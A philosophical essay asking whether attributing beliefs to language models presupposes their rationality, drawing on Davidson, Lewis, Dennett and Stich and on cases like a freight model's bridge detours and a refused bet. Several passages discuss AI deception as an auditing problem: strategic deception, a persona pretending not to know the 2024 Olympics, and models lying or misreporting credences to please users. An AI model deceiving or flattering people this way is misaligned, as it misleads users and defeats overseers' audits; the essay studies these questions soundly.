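# Does attributing beliefs to AI systems presuppose the rationality we want to test?

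## What it means to say that a language model believes something

A language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next word. People who work with these programs routinely describe them as believing things. An engineer says that a coding assistant thinks a file is missing, or a safety researcher suspects that a model knew its answer was false. Both are making a belief attribution, which is a claim, however it is reached, that a system takes a given proposition to be true.

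When people attribute beliefs to one another, they assume that the other person's beliefs are mostly true, fit together, and guide what the person does. This assumption rarely causes trouble between people, but it may with a language model, because people often want to find out whether the model's beliefs are true, consistent and connected to its behavior.

### Weights, conversations and personas

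Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, describe how a language model produces text. Given "The cat sat on the", the model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). It does this by converting each token into a long list of numbers and revising those lists through many layers of calculation, so that the list for "sat" comes to carry information about "cat". The program then picks a fairly probable token, adds it to the text and runs again. The fixed numbers that govern the calculation are called weights, and developers set them during training. The temporary numbers that the model computes while processing a particular text are called activations.

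Language models are trained in two main phases. In pre-training, developers adjust the model's weights until it predicts a vast body of text well. In post-training, they adjust the weights further to make the answers they want more likely. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) argue that a model learns in pre-training to simulate many characters, or personas, because predicting a story or a forum thread requires some grasp of what the people in it think and want. They argue that post-training then refines one of these personas, the helpful "Assistant" that users talk to.

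It isn't obvious what would hold the beliefs. One candidate is the model itself, as defined by its weights. Beckmann and Butlin (2026), in *Where is the Mind?*, report a standard objection, that the same weights produce such different behaviour in different contexts that no single set of beliefs describes it all. They prefer either the model as it runs in one conversation, which they call a virtual instance, or a candidate that involves the persona. They argue that more than the transcript connects a conversation, because the model carries processed information forward from token to token. In Llama 3 70B, which is far smaller than the leading models, the prediction at the 101st token draws on 64,000 separate channels from earlier positions.

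What we count as the believer affects any verdict about rationality. Suppose a model tells one user that a drug is harmless and another that it is dangerous. The believer looks inconsistent if it is the model's weights. But if each conversation has its own believer, then two believers disagree, and neither has to be inconsistent.

### Belief, credence and desire

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) uses "belief" to mean, roughly, taking something to be the case. A belief need not involve reflection or doubt. Most people believe that they have heads, for example. Belief and desire are both propositional attitudes, which are stances towards a proposition, the thing that a sentence expresses. Someone can believe that the match will go ahead, want it to go ahead, or fear that it will, and the proposition is the same each time.

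Credence is a degree of belief on a scale from 0 to 1. A person with credence 0.25 in rain today thinks the chance of rain is one in four. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (Chalmers, 2025) also distinguishes beliefs that a system holds but isn't using from judgments that are currently active. In a neural network, those beliefs would be stored in the weights, and the judgments would appear in the activations.

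Chalmers has a practical reason for wanting to identify a system's attitudes as well as the topics it represents. An AI system might represent the outbreak of a war because it believes one has started or because war is its goal. Anyone responsible for the system would want to know which, but finding that the concept "war" is active isn't enough to tell.

It is hard to separate a person's beliefs from their desires by watching their behaviour. A man who leaves his umbrella at home may believe that it won't rain, or he may expect rain and enjoy getting wet. To infer either his beliefs or his desires from what he does, we have to assume something about the other.

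### Three standards of rationality

"Rational" covers several things that an auditor would test in different ways. One is coherence, which means that beliefs fit together. A person's beliefs are incoherent if they believe that every bridge on a list is closed, that the Mill Bridge is on the list, and that the Mill Bridge is open, because these cannot all be true. Credences, or degrees of belief, are coherent if they follow the rules of probability. A credence of 0.7 that it will rain and 0.5 that it won't are incoherent together because they add up to 1.2 instead of 1.

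Responsiveness to evidence, a separate standard, concerns how beliefs change with new information, such as whether someone becomes less confident that a bridge is safe after an engineer reports a crack. A third standard is acting in ways that suit one's beliefs and aims. Someone who believes that the bridge is about to collapse, wants to live, and drives onto it anyway fails this standard, even if the belief is sound.

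A system can meet one of these standards and fail another. A conspiracy theorist may have consistent beliefs but never revise them in response to evidence. A smoker may follow the medical evidence, draw the right conclusions and still smoke. Even meeting every standard doesn't guarantee true beliefs, since careful reasoning from misleading evidence can lead to false ones.

All three standards have counterparts in philosophical accounts of belief. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists causal relations that many philosophers consider characteristic of belief: beliefs typically lead to further beliefs that follow from them, arise from perception in good conditions, combine with desires to produce intentions, and are expressed in sincere assertions. The word "typically" allows for exceptions but doesn't specify how many. Some philosophers, known as normativists, describe the connection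 in terms of what ought to happen. They hold that a belief is by its nature defective if it is false, unjustified or at odds with the believer's other attitudes.

### Three views of one bridge

Suppose a city uses a language model to manage freight traffic. The dispatcher asks whether the Mill Bridge is safe, and the model replies that it is. Later in the same conversation, the model plans the day's routes and sends every lorry on a four-mile detour around the bridge. Does the model believe that the bridge is safe?

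According to interpretationism, a language model's beliefs and desires are those that make the best rational sense of everything it does. Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman's statement of the view, cited in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (Smolin and Wilder, 2026), includes rationality in the definition: a system has certain beliefs and desires if and only if its actions are predicted well enough by "the hypothesis that it is rational and has those beliefs and desires".

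Several hypotheses would fit the bridge case. The model may believe that the bridge is unsafe and want to avoid alarming the dispatcher, or it may believe that the bridge is safe and want to keep lorries off a noisy street. Or it may have credence 0.97 that the bridge will hold, which is high enough to say "safe" in conversation. With a 0.03 chance of collapse, the detour still makes sense if a collapse would be more than about 33 times as bad as four extra miles, which it surely would be.

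An interpretationist could rule out some interpretations through further observation, for example by telling the model that noise no longer matters and seeing whether the routes change. But Donald Davidson and Daniel Dennett, the best-known defenders of interpretationism, both accept that two incompatible interpretations will sometimes fit the evidence equally well, and that there may then be no fact about which is correct.

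Representationalists hold that a belief is an internal state that carries content and plays a certain role in the system. They would therefore search the model's activations for a state that represents the bridge as safe or unsafe, and then find out what it does. If altering that state changed both the spoken answer and the routes, it would be a good candidate for a belief about the bridge. They might instead find a state representing danger that drives the routes but doesn't affect the answer, or find nothing relevant because the model was copying a pattern of detours from old route plans. Goldstein and Levinstein think the question of machine belief will be easier to answer on this view than on interpretationism, since researchers have complete access to a model's internals but only limited evidence from its behaviour. Even with that access, researchers still need to know which role a state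 must play to count as a belief.

According to dispositionalism, to believe something is to have a certain pattern of tendencies. Someone who believes that a bridge is safe tends to say so when asked, rely on its safety when making plans, accept what follows from its being safe, and show surprise on learning otherwise. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the appeal of this view with an imaginary alien, Rudolfo, who becomes a tax lawyer and football fan. It seems natural to credit him with beliefs about tax deadlines even if nobody knows what is inside his head.

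A dispositionalist would check how much of the pattern the traffic model displays. It is disposed to say "safe" but seems not to be disposed to plan accordingly, so the most accurate answer might be that it believes the proposition in some respects and not in others. But someone can hold a belief without showing it. A Muscovite in 1937 who thinks Stalin's purges wrong will hardly say so in public, so most present-day dispositionalists take the believer's other beliefs and desires into account when they specify the relevant dispositions. Similarly, if the model wants quiet streets, its detours are weak evidence of what it thinks of the bridge.

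The three views overlap. Goldstein and Levinstein treat dispositionalism as closely related to interpretationism, and Beckmann and Butlin note that representationalists can accept the interpretationist's behavioural criteria while requiring more. If a user mentions a personal detail and the model draws on it later, an interpretationist may take this as enough to say that something in the system formed and used a belief. A representationalist may agree, but will also look for a representation of that detail that plays a role in the model's processing.

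### Why auditors need to attribute beliefs

An auditor here is anyone who examines an AI system to find out whether others can trust it. Much of that work does not require attributing beliefs to the system. Counting wrong answers, for example, requires only an answer key. But whether a false answer is a lie depends on what the model believes. If a model says the Mill Bridge is safe when it is cracked, the answer is an honest error if the model believed it, and a lie only if the model believed otherwise. The two problems also need different remedies, since better data about bridges will not fix a model that already knows about the crack.

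Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, focus on strategic deception, a systematic attempt to cause a false belief in someone in order to bring about some outcome. A stick insect doesn't meet this definition, because it misleads predators merely by having the body it has. A poker player who bluffs does, because the player chooses the bluff for its effect on what an opponent thinks. To tell whether an AI system's behaviour is strategic deception, an auditor has to make claims about the system's beliefs and goals. Smith and colleagues think such claims are difficult to establish at best, and that for current models the facts may not settle them.

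This again raises the question of who holds the belief. Marks and colleagues imagine a model that can simulate Alice, whose knowledge runs to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. Its developers train it to deny knowing anything about the 2024 Olympics. The model might learn to simulate an Alice who pretends not to know, or it might switch to Bob when asked about them. The user gets the same misleading answer either way, but if the model switches to Bob, no persona has lied, because Bob doesn't know about the 2024 Olympics.

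To test whether a model is rational or honest, an auditor must first say what it believes, and doing so may require assuming that the model is largely rational. An interpretationist faced with the traffic model will look for a belief and a desire that make the detour sensible, and will probably find some, even if in fact one part of the system has no connection with another. The other two views may contain a less obvious version of the same assumption, in the role that an internal state must play or in the pattern of behaviour that counts as typical of a belief.

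Goldstein and Levinstein discuss a problem that shows how much room this leaves for interpretation. Models sometimes give very different answers to slightly different wordings of a question. This could mean that they have no stable beliefs, or that each conversation creates a new agent with its own beliefs. It could also mean that the beliefs are stable and the varying answers are lies told in pursuit of a constant goal, such as pleasing the user. An auditor would respond quite differently to each explanation, but the varying answers alone are not enough to tell which is right.

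### Whether models have beliefs at all

Some writers think there is nothing to attribute. *AI and World Models* (2026) flatly denies that a language model contains beliefs, and traces our readiness to see them in chatbots to an unreliable human instinct. Hattangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, argue that words have literal meaning only when certain intentions lie behind them, and that language models cannot plausibly have those intentions. If they are right, the traffic model did not assert that the bridge is safe, so it can hardly have lied about it.

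*Deflating Deflationism* (Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues, 2025) examines two common arguments for this kind of scepticism. The first is based on brittleness. A student who does well on one tutor's arithmetic tests but no better than chance on everyone else's probably hasn't learned arithmetic, and models too can fail when a task changes slightly. Grzankowski and colleagues reply that a failure may have a more local cause. A model that miscounts the letter r in "strawberry" receives the word in chunks, without direct access to its letters, so the mistake tells us little about its ability to reason. The second argument is that training in prediction explains a model's output without any appeal to a mind. But as Goldstein and Levinstein point out, representing the world may be an efficient way to predict text about it. Grzankowski and colleagues defend the modest position that attributing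 beliefs and desires to a model can be reasonable, while attributing consciousness calls for much more caution.

There are also intermediate positions about the characters. Marks and colleagues think it is sensible to discuss a persona's beliefs but more fraught to ascribe beliefs to the underlying model. *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations* (2026) goes further and defends the view that such characters exist and have beliefs, against the view that they are illusions.

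An audit can proceed without settling any of this if it uses Chalmers's notion of quasi-belief. His abstract for the Simons Foundation seminar *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models* describes the systems we talk to as "quasi-agents" with quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires. Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, quotes his definition, on which a system has a quasi-belief if its behaviour is interpretable as believing the proposition, under an appropriate scheme of interpretation. Interpretationists say the same about belief itself, but Chalmers only stipulates the definition and takes no stand on whether quasi-beliefs are real beliefs. He admits that the definition is easy to satisfy; a robot vacuum cleaner with a map has quasi-beliefs about the shape of the flat.

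Congdon doubts that a model's quasi-beliefs deserve to be called psychological states, because a single instruction to play a villain can reverse them. This objection is strongest if the believer is the model as a whole. If the believer is the persona, the instruction introduces a different believer and leaves the first one's quasi-beliefs unchanged.

The definition of quasi-belief is undemanding, which is mostly an advantage for an auditor. Even someone certain that machines have no minds has reason to ask whether the traffic model quasi-believes that the bridge is safe, because the answer bears on where the model will send the next lorry. But the definition relies on an "appropriate" scheme of interpretation, and it leaves open whether an appropriate scheme has to make the system rational.

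## Why many philosophers hold that belief requires rationality

The American philosopher Donald Davidson argued that nobody can work out what a speaker believes without finding the speaker largely rational and largely right about the world. Philosophers call this the principle of charity. Davidson thought interpreters had no choice but to follow it. In his view, an interpreter who finds no sense in a speaker has no beliefs, even foolish ones, to attribute to that speaker.

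### Interpreting a stranger from scratch

Davidson's teacher, W. V. O. Quine, imagined someone translating an unknown language with only the speakers' behaviour as evidence. Davidson turned this into radical interpretation, the task of working out what someone means and believes without knowing anything about either in advance. He wanted to find out what an interpreter must assume without aids such as dictionaries and a shared culture, not to describe how people learn languages.

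Suppose a woman says "tolu" whenever a rabbit runs past. She may mean "there's a rabbit" and correctly believe that there is one, or mean "there's a fox" and mistakenly believe that there is a fox each time. An interpreter can't work out what she means without knowing what she believes, or what she believes without knowing what she means. Ludwig, in *Rationality, Language, and the Principle of Charity*, quotes Davidson's description of holding a sentence true as a "vector of two forces", the speaker's belief and the sentence's meaning. The interpreter observes only their combined effect, which different pairs of belief and meaning could produce.

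Davidson assumes that the interpreter knows which sentences the woman holds true. She accepts some of them, such as her sentence for "two and two make four", whatever is going on around her. She accepts others only when particular things happen, and the interpreter can use these to start working out what she believes, provided the interpreter assumes that her beliefs about her surroundings are mostly true. On that assumption, a belief regularly prompted by rabbits is probably about rabbits.

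The interpreter then goes back and forth between meanings and beliefs, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Davidson* explains. A first set of meanings suggests further beliefs. If those beliefs don't fit what the speaker does, the interpreter revises the meanings and tries again until both are stable. If the woman also says "tolu" when a hare passes, she may be mistaking hares for rabbits, or the word may cover both. The second explanation is more plausible if she hunts and cooks both animals in the same way.

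Davidson wanted the finished theory to state, for every sentence of the language, the conditions under which it is true. For German, one such statement would be "'Schnee ist weiss' is true if and only if snow is white". But "if and only if" requires only that both halves be true or both false, so "'Schnee ist weiss' is true if and only if grass is green" is also true. Davidson answered that the theory has to work for the whole language. An interpreter who connects "Schnee" with grass will soon struggle to make sense of what Germans say when they are shovelling snow.

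### Coherence and correspondence

In later work Davidson divided charity into two principles. The principle of coherence requires an interpreter to find a speaker's beliefs, desires and actions largely rational. The principle of correspondence requires the interpreter to find the speaker's beliefs largely true, particularly those about the immediate surroundings. The arguments for the two principles are quite different, and the one for coherence is much stronger.

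The argument begins with the observation that nobody can have just one belief. In Ludwig's example, a person who believes that there is a gun in the desk drawer must also believe that guns fire bullets, drawers open, desks are solid, and much more. Someone who accepted none of this wouldn't have the concepts that the belief requires.

To treat a movement as something a person did, we also have to see what point it had for that person. For example, a driver presses the brake because she wants to stop and believes that the brake will stop the car.

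Ludwig admits that this isn't enough, because someone could meet both conditions and still reason badly most of the time. The rest of the argument depends on imagining a person whose attitudes become less and less coherent. Suppose she tells us the shop is shut and then walks there to buy milk. We can still make sense of that. But suppose she also denies wanting milk, offers the shopkeeper a leaf for it, is astonished when he refuses, and is astonished again when he changes his mind. At some point we no longer know what it would mean to say that she believes the shop is shut. Ludwig doesn't think there is an exact cut-off, since "agent" is a vague word, but he concludes that anything with beliefs must be largely rational. On this view, an irrational belief is a local departure from a pattern that otherwise makes sense.

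The argument for correspondence runs as follows:

1. A radical interpreter can observe only what speakers do and what happens around them.
2. On that evidence, the interpreter can identify a speaker's beliefs only by assuming that they are mostly true of whatever prompts them.
3. Language is by nature a means of communication, so public evidence must be enough to interpret any speaker correctly.
4. Therefore every speaker's beliefs about the surroundings are mostly true.

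Ludwig objects to the third step. A language can serve for communication if people with similar beliefs and surroundings can interpret one another. Davidson needs the far stronger claim that any possible interpreter can interpret any speaker in any circumstances. Real interpreters also know a lot about what people tend to notice and want, so they can often interpret speakers without the principle.

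Davidson also argued that an all-knowing interpreter would have to share most of our beliefs to understand us. Since all of the interpreter's beliefs are true, most of ours must be true too. Stich (1985), in *Could Man Be an Irrational Animal?*, points out that this assumes what it sets out to prove, because the interpreter could understand us only if most of our beliefs were already true.

One can accept coherence and reject correspondence. Descartes imagined a demon who deceives a person about everything around him. The victim might reason perfectly from his evidence and still be wrong about nearly all of his surroundings.

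### Allowing for understandable mistakes

An interpreter who attributed as many true beliefs as possible would misinterpret some people. If every teacher and book in a child's life has told her that bats are blind, she probably believes it, and it would be unreasonable to look for another meaning of "blind" that makes her right.

David Lewis built this allowance into charity. Lewis (1974), in *Radical Interpretation*, supposes that we know every physical fact about a man called Karl, down to the charges of his particles, and asks how those facts settle what Karl believes, desires and means. A crude version of charity would give Karl our own beliefs wherever possible. Lewis prefers to require a single method of learning from evidence that would lead to roughly our beliefs from our life histories, and to roughly Karl's beliefs from his. If M is the method, E the evidence and B the resulting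 beliefs, then

M(E of ours) ≈ B of ours, and M(E of Karl) ≈ B of Karl.

The child's belief about bats passes this test, because we would have believed the same if we had had her schooling. Lewis writes "approximately" because upbringing can affect the method as well as the evidence. For example, Karl may never have learned to beware of hasty generalisation.

Lewis adds a rationalisation principle for action. Karl's action should have the highest expected utility of his options at the time, where expected utility is the average value of an option's possible outcomes, weighted by his credence in each. Suppose he posts a £50 vase and turns down insurance that costs £5. If he cares only about the money, this makes sense only when his credence that the vase will break is at most 0.1. An interpreter who has reason to think his credence is higher must conclude that he values the vase at less than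 £50. Either way, Karl's credences must be coherent enough to compare his options, so the interpreter assumes some coherence before looking at anything he does.

Davidson starts from the sentences a speaker holds true. Lewis thinks this puts too much weight on language. He would first work out the speaker's beliefs and desires from all of their behaviour and history, treating speech as just more behaviour, and then work out what their words mean. An interpreter no longer has to work out belief and meaning together, although this is still necessary for belief and desire.

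For Lewis, these principles belong to a common-sense theory of persons. The theory defines belief, because nothing counts as a system of beliefs and desires unless it more or less fits the theory. It also includes the factual claim that nearly every human being has such a system. So we could find out that Karl has no beliefs, but not that he has a system of beliefs and desires that doesn't even roughly fit the theory.

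Lewis later loosened this requirement for individuals. In *Postscripts to "Radical Interpretation"* (1983), he describes a mass-produced pocket calculator in which a certain hardware state stores a particular number. In one faulty unit the same state has different effects, but we still say it stores the number, because that is what it does in calculators of that model. Similarly, Karl might believe he is a fool because he is in the state that plays the role of that belief in most people, even if it plays no such role in him. Lewis insists that such cases must be exceptions.

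Richard Grandy's alternative is the principle of humanity. As Wikipedia's *Richard Grandy* summarises it, an interpreter should assume that a speaker's beliefs and desires are connected to one another and to reality in some way, and attribute the attitudes "one supposes one would have oneself in those circumstances". This leaves more room for bad reasoning. For example, an onlooker might say that tails is due after a coin has landed heads five times. An interpreter who is trying to maximise agreement has to count that belief against the interpretation, but one who follows Grandy and has been tempted by the same thought can readily attribute it.

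### Dennett and the prediction of behaviour

In *Intentional Systems*, Daniel Dennett (1971) describes three ways to predict a chess computer's moves. From the physical stance, an observer traces the electrical events inside it. From the design stance, the observer follows its program and assumes that every part works properly. From the intentional stance, the observer assumes the computer is rational and expects it to make the best move available given its information and goals. The best chess programs of 1971 were too complex for even their designers to follow, so an opponent did best to treat the machine like an intelligent person. Dennett thinks the predictions are the same whether we call what we ascribe to the computer "beliefs" or something else.

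We assume a creature is rational because we can't predict its behavior from a list of its beliefs alone. Suppose a mouse sees a cat on its left and cheese on its right. We expect it to go right, but only because we assume it will infer from "there is a cat to the left" and "if there is a cat to the left, I had better not go left" that it had better not go left. Without that assumption, we can't rule out that it will walk up to the cat. Dennett therefore holds that anyone who ascribes beliefs to a creature must also suppose that it believes what follows from them.

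Dennett knows that no real creature manages this completely. If a creature draws such conclusions about some subjects but not others, an observer could write a separate rule for each subject. But as the exceptions multiply, the predictions get clumsier, until it is easier to stop attributing beliefs to the creature and study how it works. Dennett rejects the suggestion that the concept of belief should allow for some error. If games between weak chess players contain three unnoticed illegal moves on average, it doesn't follow that they are playing a variant that allows three illegal moves.

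Dennett therefore thinks that we have no stable way to interpret people who contradict themselves. If we take them at their word, we attribute an irrational set of beliefs to them, and if we insist that they are rational, we have to say that they can't mean what they say. He thinks that looking inside the head wouldn't help. A neurological theory might predict every sentence a person would assent to, but whether it described the person's beliefs or "merely a set of assent-inducers" would still depend on how consistent, reasonable and true those sentences were.

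Dennett acknowledges that using rationality in this way takes intelligence for granted and leaves psychology to explain it. If he asked a thousand American mathematicians for seven times five, he would bet that more than nine hundred would say thirty-five. Someone who knew nothing about brains could make the same bet, so winning it would not confirm any theory of how brains do arithmetic.

Dennett appeals to natural selection to explain why we should expect creatures to be rational enough for us to attribute beliefs to them. He argues that a capacity for belief would be useless unless the beliefs were generally true. Stich replies with experiments by John Garcia and colleagues, who gave rats food or drink with a distinctive flavour and then made them ill with radiation. After a single episode the rats avoided the flavour, and other laboratories found the same effect when the radiation came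 as much as twelve hours later. In the wild, many of the illnesses that cause rats to avoid a flavour may have nothing to do with food. The rats' rule would then produce mostly false beliefs, if they are beliefs, but evolution could still favour it, since avoiding a harmless food does a rat far less harm than eating a poisonous one. This seems right, and it means that natural selection can't guarantee the rationality that Dennett needs.

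### Three readings of charity

Davidson, Lewis and Dennett treat charity as part of what belief is. Philosophers call this the constitutive reading. It implies that a creature that isn't largely rational has no beliefs.

The principle of charity has weaker readings. It might be a source of evidence: we know from experience that people are mostly sensible, so an interpretation that makes someone look silly is probably mistaken. Or it might be a heuristic, a convenient assumption to start with and to drop when it stops helping.

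Gibson (2010), in *Freud, Modularity, and the Principle of Charity*, similarly sorts readings of Quine into pragmatic, constitutive and heuristic ones, and tentatively prefers the constitutive. Commentators disagree about which reading is right. Quine's maxim, which Ludwig quotes, is that startlingly false assertions "are likely to turn on hidden differences of language", and the word "likely" fits the evidential reading at least as well as the constitutive one.

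Suppose a colleague seems to say that a meeting is on Tuesday and, a minute later, that it is on Thursday. Someone who uses charity as a heuristic will first ask whether they misheard, and if they didn't, will accept that she is muddled. Someone who treats charity as evidence will weigh how likely each explanation is. If people mishear a day once in fifty conversations and flatly contradict themselves once in a thousand, mishearing is twenty times as likely, although a recording could overturn that conclusion. A defender of the constitutive reading can also accept that she is muddled about the meeting, but not that most of her beliefs are muddled in this way. If they seem to be, then either the interpretation is wrong or she has no beliefs, and no recording could show otherwise. On this view, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy attributes to Davidson, evidence can overturn any particular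 attribution of belief but never charity itself. Anyone testing whether something is rational therefore needs to know which reading they are relying on.

Gibson argues that the constitutive reading is false. His counterexample is a module, a separable part of the mind, modelled on Freud's id. It engages in wish-fulfilment and doesn't follow rational norms. Gibson doesn't need Freud to be right, only for such a module to be scientifically possible. Defenders of charity might reply that the principle applies to whole people and not to their parts. Gibson rejects this reply, but it has some force, since Davidson himself explained certain kinds of irrationality by supposing that a mind can be partly divided.

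### The card task and the case for human irrationality

Psychologists have much evidence that people reason badly, and one of their best-known experiments is the selection task of Peter Wason and Philip Johnson-Laird. In the version that Ludwig describes, four cards show E, C, 5 and 4, and each card has a letter on one side and a number on the other. Students have to find out whether every card with a vowel also has an odd number, by turning over as few cards as possible. The right choice is E and 4, since only these could pair a vowel with an even number. Many people choose E and 5, although nothing on the back of the 5 could break the rule.

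Stich reports that five of the 128 university students who tried one version got it right. People do far better with familiar material. When the rule was that a sealed envelope must carry a fivepenny stamp, 22 out of 24 chose correctly. Some of those who fail agree that the rule is false when shown that a card they left out breaks it, but still insist that they didn't need to see that card.

The Oxford philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen denied that any such experiment could show people to be irrational. As Stich presents Cohen's 1981 argument, we arrive at the rules of good reasoning by collecting ordinary people's intuitive judgments about particular inferences and finding the simplest principles that account for most of them. A psychologist describing people's underlying ability to reason would organise the same judgments in the same way, so the two sets of principles must match. On this view,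 people's mistakes are lapses of attention or memory, and they don't show that the ability itself is faulty, just as a slip of the tongue doesn't show that the speaker is ignorant of grammar.

Stich uses Cohen's comparison with grammar to argue against him. French and Korean speakers have different linguistic abilities, so people may also differ in their ability to reason. Cohen would then have to say whose intuitions set the standard. If each person's own intuitions do, nobody's settled habits of reasoning can be bad, and if the majority's do, a common mistake becomes correct. For example, most people seem to ignore regression to the mean, the tendency of extreme results to be followed by more ordinary ones, and they are wrong to do so even if they are the majority. Stich would instead use the considered judgments of experts as the standard. This leaves open who the experts are, but it fits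 how sensible people stop trusting their first impressions when they learn some statistics.

In *Dennett on Intentional Systems*, first published in 1981, Stich (2011) argues against Dennett with an everyday example. A boy at a lemonade stand gives Stich the wrong change. Stich concludes that the boy isn't very good at sums yet, not that he thinks a quarter is worth 23 cents or wants to steal two cents. We describe people this way all the time, and these descriptions are not unstable.

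Stich also explains why some failures do make us doubt our attributions. Oscar, a safety engineer, doesn't stop an operation that leads to an explosion. His data implied danger, but nobody could have known this until a mathematician proved a new theorem six months later. Otto, a junior employee, has to order an evacuation if a red light flashes. He says that he had memorised the instruction, was paying attention and saw the light, but that it never occurred to him to order the evacuation. Both men failed to draw a conclusion that followed from what they knew, so both fall short of ideal rationality. Yet we accept Oscar's excuse and suspect that Otto is hiding something. Stich thinks this is because we judge other people by comparing them with ourselves, and we can easily imagine making Oscar's mistake but not Otto's.

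Christopher Cherniak took a position between these two, arguing in 1986 that having beliefs requires only minimal rationality. A believer must make some of the appropriate inferences, but there is no particular set that every believer must make. Ludwig describes the thought experiment behind this view, in which people find our hard inferences easy and our easy ones hard, but he doubts that it makes sense. To make the inferences we find hard, these people would need concepts like ours, and we wouldn't say that someone had the concept "and" if they couldn't infer "it is red" from "it is red and round". This is a good point about the simplest inferences. It doesn't show that believers must be rational in much beyond them, and Ludwig himself notes that the imagined people needn't have incoherent beliefs.

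### Does a rational background answer Stich?

Ludwig thinks that the experiments don't show that people are irrational. Before psychologists can say that a student got the card task wrong, they have to assume that she understood the instructions, wanted to follow them, and pointed to a card because she thought it needed turning over. They can identify her mistake only because so much else about her makes sense. He says an experiment could show at most that people fall short of some standard. He borrows a comparison from Ernest Sosa: if human eyesight is poor by some superhuman measure, it doesn't follow that most of us can't see.

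He also suggests that the students' answers are less foolish than they look. When a card sharp says "If it has this mark on the back, it's an ace", we take him to imply that all the aces are marked. Someone who hears the rule about vowels as working both ways has a reason to turn over the 5. But this can't be the whole explanation, because on that reading any of the four cards could break the rule, so the students should have asked for all of them. Ludwig says they overlooked the 4 through inattention, which amounts to admitting that they made a mistake.

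Ludwig's main point doesn't really conflict with Stich's. Stich attacked the idea that believers must be fully rational and the conclusion that no experiment could reveal systematic irrationality, and Ludwig defends neither. He can agree that nearly everyone fails a whole class of reasoning problems and still hold that people are largely rational.

Ludwig thinks the background against which mistakes stand out has to be largely rational, whereas Stich thinks it has to be largely like us. The difference hardly matters when one human interprets another, because we take ourselves to be roughly rational. It would matter with a creature that reasoned flawlessly by steps we found bizarre. Ludwig would readily count it as a believer, but Stich thinks we would be unable to say what it believed. Both expect mistakes to stand out against a background we understand, so that observation can't settle their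 disagreement.

Perhaps we can recognise an irrational belief only when it is surrounded by sensible ones, but a mind could still be full of irrational beliefs that we can't recognise. To rule this out, Ludwig uses the example of an imagined person who becomes less and less coherent until there seems to be nobody there to interpret. The example is convincing for extreme incoherence, but we learn little from it about moderately irrational minds, and Ludwig doesn't specify how rational a mind must be to count as "largely rational".

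In the card task, at least, the experimenters needed to assume fairly little about the students. They had to assume that the students understood the rule and were trying to answer, but not that the students would look for the card that could prove the rule false, which was what the experiment tested.

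## When the rationality assumption makes a test circular

If an auditor has to assume that a model is rational in order to find out what it believes, it is hard to see how the auditor could then test whether it is rational. The objection runs as follows:

1. To test whether a system is rational, an auditor must know what it believes.
2. To find out what it believes, the auditor must assume that it is rational.
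3. A test that assumes a system is rational cannot show that it is irrational.
4. Therefore no test can show that a system is irrational.

The argument fails because "rational" changes meaning partway through. The second premise is plausible only if the word means "mostly rational". Davidson required only that of believers, and even Dennett, who required more, knew that no real creature is perfectly rational. Someone who is mostly rational can still make particular mistakes. A proofreader who sees "recieve" assumes that the writer meant "receive". She can assume this only because the writer spells most words correctly, but she has still found a spelling mistake.

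An auditor can also assume that a model meets one standard of rationality to work out what it believes, then test it against another. *Dutch Books for Language Models* (2026) describes such an experiment on OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B. The researchers asked the model 14 forecasting questions for each of 100 stock-days, then looked for sets of bets that would make money from its forecasts whatever happened. As in the card task, they had to assume that the model understood the questions and was trying to answer them, but not that it would pass the test. Its forecasts often broke the rules of probability. On 48 of the 100 stock-days, such bets would have guaranteed a profit of at least 0.1 percent of the money staked.

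The objection does succeed when the norm we assume is the one we are testing. Meacham and Weisberg (2011) describe such a case in *Representation Theorems and the Foundations of Decision Theory*. If we work out people's credences and desires from their choices by assuming that they always maximise expected utility, it makes no sense to ask whether they ought to maximise it, because anyone with credences and desires already does.

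### A refused bet

Suppose a model says that there is a 60% chance of rain tomorrow. We offer it a bet that gains 2 points if it rains and loses 1 point if it doesn't, and the model refuses. Smolin and Wilder raise a case like this and ask whether it shows that the model has no coherent beliefs. With a credence of 0.6, the expected gain is

0.6 × 2 − 0.4 × 1 = 0.8 points.

The bet breaks even when 2p = 1 − p, where p is the credence in rain, so the break-even credence is one third. A model that is 60% confident of rain and wants to maximize its average points should therefore accept. But the refusal can be explained in several ways.

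The model may be averse to risk. For example, it might need 10 points to pass a test and have exactly 10. Winning two more points would not help it, and losing one would make it fail. More generally, refusing is rational at a credence of 0.6 whenever losing one point is more than 1.5 times as bad as winning two points is good.

The model may also refuse a bet because it doesn't care about points. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) observe something similar about money in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*. Researchers can offer a language model a bet, but they can't pay it, and it isn't clear that the model would care if they could. Indifference would explain one refusal but not fifty in a row, since an indifferent model has no more reason to refuse than to accept. That many refusals would need a further explanation, such as a trained reluctance to gamble.

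The model may also have misread the question. If it thinks it stands to gain 1 point and lose 2, the expected gain is −0.2 points and the break-even credence is two thirds, so it is right to refuse. The phrase "odds of 2 to 1" is easy to misread this way. Other misreadings wouldn't justify refusing. A model that thought it was betting against rain, with 2 points to gain and 1 to lose, should still accept, because the expected gain would be 0.2 points.

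Finally, the report may be insincere. If the model's real credence is 0.2 and it said 60% to please a farmer who is hoping for rain, the bet has an expected gain of −0.4 points. A report can also be wrong without any wish to please, because fine-tuning may lead a model to state systematically distorted probabilities, as Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) point out in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*.

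These explanations predict different behaviour, so an auditor can look for evidence that favours one. The auditor could offer the model the other side of the same bet, which gains 1 point if it stays dry and loses 2 if it rains. A model whose true credence in rain is 0.2 should accept, for an expected gain of 0.4 points. A risk-averse model whose true credence is 0.6 should refuse, because it would expect to lose 0.8. Asking the model to restate the terms would help rule out a misreading.

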